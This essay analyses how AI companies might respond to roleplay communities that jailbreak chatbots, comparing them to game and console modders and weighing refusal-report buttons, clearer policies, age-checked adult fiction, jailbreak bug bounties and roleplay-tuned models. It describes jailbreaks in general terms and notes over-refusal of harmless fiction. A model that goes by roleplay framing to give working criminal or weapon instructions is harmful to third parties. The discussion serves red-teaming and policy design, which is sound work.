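A company that follows roleplay forums will soon know a good deal about what their members want, and then has to decide whether to help them, fight them or leave them alone. It should help with dark but lawful fiction, fix refusals that block harmless stories, and pay carefully chosen testers to look for ways to extract dangerous instructions. Selling explicit fiction to adults makes sense for some companies but not others. No company should supply sexual stories about children or directions for making a weapon, however many people ask.

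Makers of toys, games and music faced similar decisions long before chatbots existed.

### When other companies fought their modders

In *Harnessing the Hackers* (2006), Flowers introduced the idea of outlaw innovation. Outlaw users may have the same skills and early needs as lead users, but they often hide from the manufacturer because they are breaking its rules, so a company can't simply invite them to a workshop.

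Flowers describes five ways in which companies respond to outlaw users, often several at once. They monitor them, attack them in court, adapt their ideas for new products, influence them by supplying official tools, or absorb them by buying their work and hiring them. For example, the games company Valve bought Counter-Strike, which began in 1999 as a player-made modification of its game Half-Life, and hired the lead modder.

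Microsoft went from hostility to cooperation over Kinect, a 2010 Xbox accessory for controlling games by movement and speech. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the electronics company Adafruit offered a prize for free software that would make Kinect work with other computers. Microsoft responded that it would work with law enforcement to keep the device "tamper-resistant". Adafruit raised the prize to $3,000, and a hacker in Spain won it within days. About two weeks after Adafruit's offer, a Microsoft director said the company had left the connection unprotected "by design" (kai_hiwatari, 2010, *Microsoft Says Kinect Left Open By Design*).

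Microsoft had an obvious reason to change its mind because, as EFF pointed out, everyone who wanted to tinker with a Kinect had to buy one first.

Console makers have the opposite incentive, because they often sell the console cheaply and earn the money back on games. Sony treated modifications to its robot dog, Aibo, differently from modifications to its PlayStation Portable console. In 2001, it demanded that a customer take down software for Aibo, but it backed down after owners protested, and it released official programming tools the next year. Sony kept fighting people who modified the PlayStation Portable, and issued frequent software updates to close the security gaps they found.

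Schulz and Wagner (2008), in *Outlaw Community Innovations*, show why a console maker might have mixed feelings about modders. In 2005, they surveyed 2,256 people on two modding websites for the original Xbox. About 20% had contributed code, and the rest used what others had made. Nearly 95% had installed a homemade media player that was much better at playing films and music than Microsoft's own software. But 66% of those who only used others' work, and 58% of contributors, said running pirated games was an important reason for modifying the console. Respondents owned about 53 games on average, of which only 13 were originals.

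The same modification made both the media player and the piracy possible, much as one jailbreak may produce both a love scene and a recipe for poison. Microsoft could have offered a better media player without allowing piracy. People who only wanted to watch films would then have had no reason to make the modification, though the survey can't show how many would have decided against it.

In *Tapping Into the Underground* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Mollick studied hackers and modders in software, telecoms, video games and DVDs. He divided them into "elites", who understand a system well enough to change it, and "kiddies", who use the elites' tools. He concluded that companies can do little to stop a community that finds a product interesting, so they should expect breaches and aim for peaceful coexistence.

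The record industry's fight against file sharing shows how fighting can backfire. Flowers reports that Napster, a music-sharing service, had 26.4 million users in February 2001. It shut down that July after a series of lawsuits. Napster's central servers had made it an easy legal target, so programmers turned to systems that didn't need them. Apple opened a legal music shop in 2003 and sold a billion downloads in under three years, yet illegal sharing continued to grow.

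Another group of researchers calls people who alter products "creative consumers". *Creative consumer* summarises their work as giving a company four options: resist these customers, discourage them but take little action, encourage them without helping, or actively enable them. McCarthy (2011) adds in *Creative Consumers* that the right choice depends partly on how able and willing customers are to modify the product, and on whether the company can track and control what they make.

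An AI company will probably need more than one of these stances. It can enable people who want better characters while resisting people who want weapon recipes. But a developer can't track or control what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, so it has to resist harmful uses before releasing the model.

### Where the comparison fails

A modified chatbot can help its user harm someone who never agreed to the risk. Sony's experience with Aibo is no guide to that danger, because a robot dog that dances harms nobody. *Companies can't dismiss consumer hackers* (SFU's Beedie School of Business, 2011) gives closer comparisons, warning of the danger when customers tinker with medicines or with the safety features of cars.

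A chatbot company is also more involved in what its customers make. Microsoft had no further part in a Kinect after selling it, but a company that runs an online chatbot produces every line of a story on its own computers and at its own expense. This gives the company more control over misuse and more responsibility for it.

Even harmless modding can damage a company's reputation. Flowers describes "Hot Coffee", a set of sexual scenes locked inside the game Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas. After players found a way to unlock them, the game received an adults-only rating and became part of a political row about video games and children. An AI company could face a similar row over something as ordinary as an explicit romance.

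The comparison works best for changes that improve a story without giving anyone a new way to hurt people. It supports working with modders on memory, style and convincing villains, but it doesn't justify offering every behaviour they manage to unlock.

### Feedback and clearer rules

The easiest way for companies to cooperate with these communities is to add a button for reporting refusals that seem wrong, with a label for fiction. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites users to report outputs that are inaccurate, biased or harmful. Refusing to write a fictional sword fight is a different problem, and a separate label would make such refusals easier to count.

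People who want forbidden material would press the button too, so training the model directly on these complaints would teach it to give in to whoever complained most. Staff should first grade a random sample of the reports. If 60 of 100 sampled reports concerned harmless stories, the share among all reports would probably be between 50% and 70%. The company could then fix the common mistakes without treating every complaint as justified.

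Clearer rules would help because many writers can't tell what companies allow. Anthropic plainly forbids depictions of sex acts and erotic chats. It also forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence, but that rule is harder to apply to a massacre narrated by a proud killer. Another rule bans sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. A user who spends an evening tormenting a prisoner played by Claude may reasonably wonder whether this breaks the rule.

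OpenAI's rules are unclear in a similar way. Its Model Spec allows erotica and gore in appropriate contexts, but OpenAI also bans using its services for "sexual violence", and a novelist could wonder whether the ban covers a scene in a book. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* that ChatGPT had permanently ruled out explicit content, although Sam Altman had just promised it to adults. People can't rely on chatbots to explain their makers' policies, so they need written policies with examples.

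As thezvi explains, the February 2025 Model Spec already classes erotica and gore as "sensitive" and hazardous information as "restricted". A company could illustrate this useful distinction with a few dozen short cases. For example, a poisoner in a story may boast, threaten the hero and name a real poison, but the model won't explain how to extract it or how much to use.

Precise rules could also help people who want to evade them. That risk is small for horror stories, because knowing exactly how much blood a model will describe doesn't make anyone more dangerous. For weapons, the company can publish the principle and keep the details of its tests private. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how AI should behave, and fiction is a good area in which to extend it.

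### Adult access with age checks

Some adults get explicit stories from general chatbots despite the rules. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post written from a harm-reduction perspective, notes that people were sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings. A service that openly allowed such stories could keep its limits on content about children and real people, so writing them there might be safer than using an uncensored model at home.

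The main danger is that children will gain access. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that users are automatically placed in the teen version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. But if the software guesses wrong, a child can remain in the adult version.

A company could reduce this danger by blocking explicit fiction for all users until they prove they are adults. A mistaken age estimate would then shut out an adult rather than let in a child. An outside firm could check each person's age, tell the company only that the user is over 18, and delete the documents, which would reduce the privacy risk of linking someone's identity to their sexual tastes. Some teenagers would still borrow a parent's account.

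This is a reasonable product for a specialist company willing to pay for age checks and support. A company that mostly sells to businesses has much less to gain, and it can refuse to write erotica without treating people who want it as dangerous.

### Paying people to report flaws

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a security flaw. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* sets out a mathematical model of when it pays a company to offer one. The company and a number of hackers all search for the same flaw, and each one's chance of finding it first is

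pᵢ = eᵢ / (d + Σⱼ eⱼ)

where eᵢ is that searcher's effort, d is the difficulty of finding the flaw, and the sum covers everyone's effort, including the company's.

The hackers differ in how much they could gain by misusing the flaw. Some would gain too little to attack, but a bounty gives them a reason to search for the flaw and report it. Others would attack if there were no bounty, but will report the flaw if the bounty is worth more to them than an attack. The rest attack anyway because they expect to gain more than the bounty.

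A bounty leads some attackers to report flaws for money instead of exploiting them. It also recruits outsiders to help with the defence, and they may find a flaw before the remaining attackers do. But the company must also pay people who were never a threat.

A made-up example shows how this can make a larger crowd less attractive. Suppose misuse of a flaw would cost a company $100,000. The company puts in 4 units of effort, two attackers put in 2 units each, and the difficulty is 2. The company offers $30,000, enough to win over only one of the attackers. Harmless newcomers then join the search with 1 unit of effort each.

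| Situation | Chance of misuse | Expected loss from misuse | Expected bounty payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 40% | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Bounty, no newcomers | 20% | $20,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| Bounty, 10 newcomers | 10% | $10,000 | $18,000 | $28,000 |
| Bounty, 30 newcomers | 5% | $5,000 | $24,000 | $29,000 |

The newcomers make the system safer, but they cost the company more than they save it. If misuse of a flaw would also hurt people outside the company, the extra $3,000 would be worth it to society.

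The example keeps everyone's effort fixed, but in the full model people adjust their effort in response to one another. The company may search less because outsiders do some of the searching. The remaining attackers may then try harder because they have a better chance of finding a flaw first. Even so, the model predicts that security improves overall, and that companies will tend to offer smaller bounties than would be best for society.

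OpenAI's bounties don't cover ordinary roleplay jailbreaks. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks, including those that only make a model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. It runs private programmes for severe risks instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. In July 2026, OpenAI made a later version of this programme permanent and raised the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI (2026) requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

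This division is sensible because a public reward for every prompt that produces a love scene would attract thousands of reports and prevent little harm, while a private reward for prompts that produce dangerous biology is more likely to get the company information it needs.

Roleplayers might be reluctant to take part, though, because reporting a jailbreak could end their own stories. Money may not persuade them. Of the Xbox modders who wrote software, 96% said they did it for fun. A company could reduce this reluctance by allowing the harmless stories people use the jailbreak for. In the bounty model, roleplayers would then gain less from keeping the flaw secret, so a smaller reward or public credit might be enough.

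Testers also need to know that the company won't punish them. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, so someone who discovers a serious flaw by accident may hesitate to investigate or report it. A legal safe harbour would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* warns that such a promise can leave a company worse off, and dishonest users could claim to be testers after the company catches them.

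Registration would deal with most of the dishonest claims. Testers could sign up first, use a separate account, report what they find within a few days and keep it private until the company has fixed it. No programme should invite the public to generate sexual material about children, because in many countries making it would be a crime even for a tester.

### Models built for roleplay

A company could also train a model for roleplay, as some open-weight developers have done. In early 2025, Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, released Wayfarer, an open-weight model for dangerous adventures. Latitude said players had complained that other models were too nice and never let them fail or die. Meeting that demand doesn't require sexual content or working criminal advice.

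Specialised models could meet much of the demand for better characters and give people a reason to stop using uncensored models, which many download for the writing. But training a model to be crueller in stories might also make it more helpful to criminals. OpenAI reportedly encountered a similar side effect while working on its adult mode. If a model is open-weight, its developer can't withdraw it after discovering the problem.

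The developer can check for this before release. It could give the model the same 1,000 requests for criminal instructions before and after the roleplay training, with fictional characters asking half of them. If unsafe answers rose from 20 to 80, the training would have changed more than the model's fiction, and the developer should not release the model.

Adventure and crime stories are a better place to start than romance. A player who wants a dangerous dungeon is less likely to become attached to the model than someone who wants a partner. Adventure may also be easier to sell to schools of game design, publishers and studios.

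### Leaving them alone

A company might prefer to have nothing to do with roleplayers. Staying away would save staff time, avoid embarrassing headlines and leave the market to sites that want it. This is different from attacking modders, and it is a respectable choice for a company whose customers mostly write software.

But the refusals that annoy roleplayers also affect other people. A model that won't describe a stabbing is less useful to a crime novelist, a history teacher or someone writing a murder-mystery party. So a company can learn from roleplayers' complaints even if it doesn't want them as customers.

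### Which needs a company can meet

| Kind of behaviour | What a company can offer | What it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Legal adult fiction | Explicit stories for people who have proved they are adults, if it wants this market | Access for minors |
| Violent or cruel fiction | Frightening villains, fights and horror, with milder settings for teenagers | Methods that would work outside the story |
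| Harm to the user | Friendly conversation, with encouragement to take breaks and routes to human help | Coaching in self-harm or starvation |
| Wrongs to others | Parody of public figures, and stories about surviving abuse | Sexual content about children, or about real people who haven't consented |
| Criminal instructions | Invented or vague details that serve the plot | Working directions, whoever asks |

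Companies can meet most of the demand for violent fiction now, but they need protections in place before they offer adult fiction and companionship. An age check or a warning doesn't make sexual content about children or working instructions for crimes acceptable, and companies have no reason to ask the people who want such material how to supply it. They can still refer those people to sources of help, as OpenAI now does when someone looks for child abuse material.

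Companionship is the hardest of these to get right from user feedback, because lonely people might highly rate a character that keeps them talking even if it harms them. The company should also ask users a month later how they are sleeping and whether they see their friends, and treat a rise in hours spent chatting as a possible warning.

### Could cooperation make evasion worse?

Working with modders might make evasion look respectable. If a company sponsored a roleplay server where some members shared characters that sexualised children, the company's name would appear beside those characters. A company can lower this risk by inviting individual writers to test a particular feature rather than endorsing their whole community, and by stating publicly from the start what it will refuse.

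Bounties raise a different worry, because people who compete to break safeguards get better at it. Secrecy agreements only partly solve this. In 2000, a music-industry group offered $10,000 to anyone who could defeat its copy protection and required winners to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Flowers, academics who said they had succeeded later published their methods.

This worry is weak for ordinary jailbreaks. People already share them online without a company's invitation, so a private programme would add little to what anyone can learn. It could add more in biology, where fewer people have the relevant knowledge, so choosing testers carefully matters more there than attracting many of them.

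Cooperation also won't end evasion. Flowers notes that modders kept producing new and unwelcome modifications after games companies had embraced them, and many of Schulz and Wagner's respondents enjoyed the hacking itself. But most respondents only used other people's modifications and may be easier to win over. A company could test this by giving a random half of its adult users better villains and fewer false refusals. If that half then tried fewer jailbreaks than the other half, and made no more requests for working criminal methods, cooperation would have reduced evasion. If that half did more of both, the critics would have a good case for ending cooperation.
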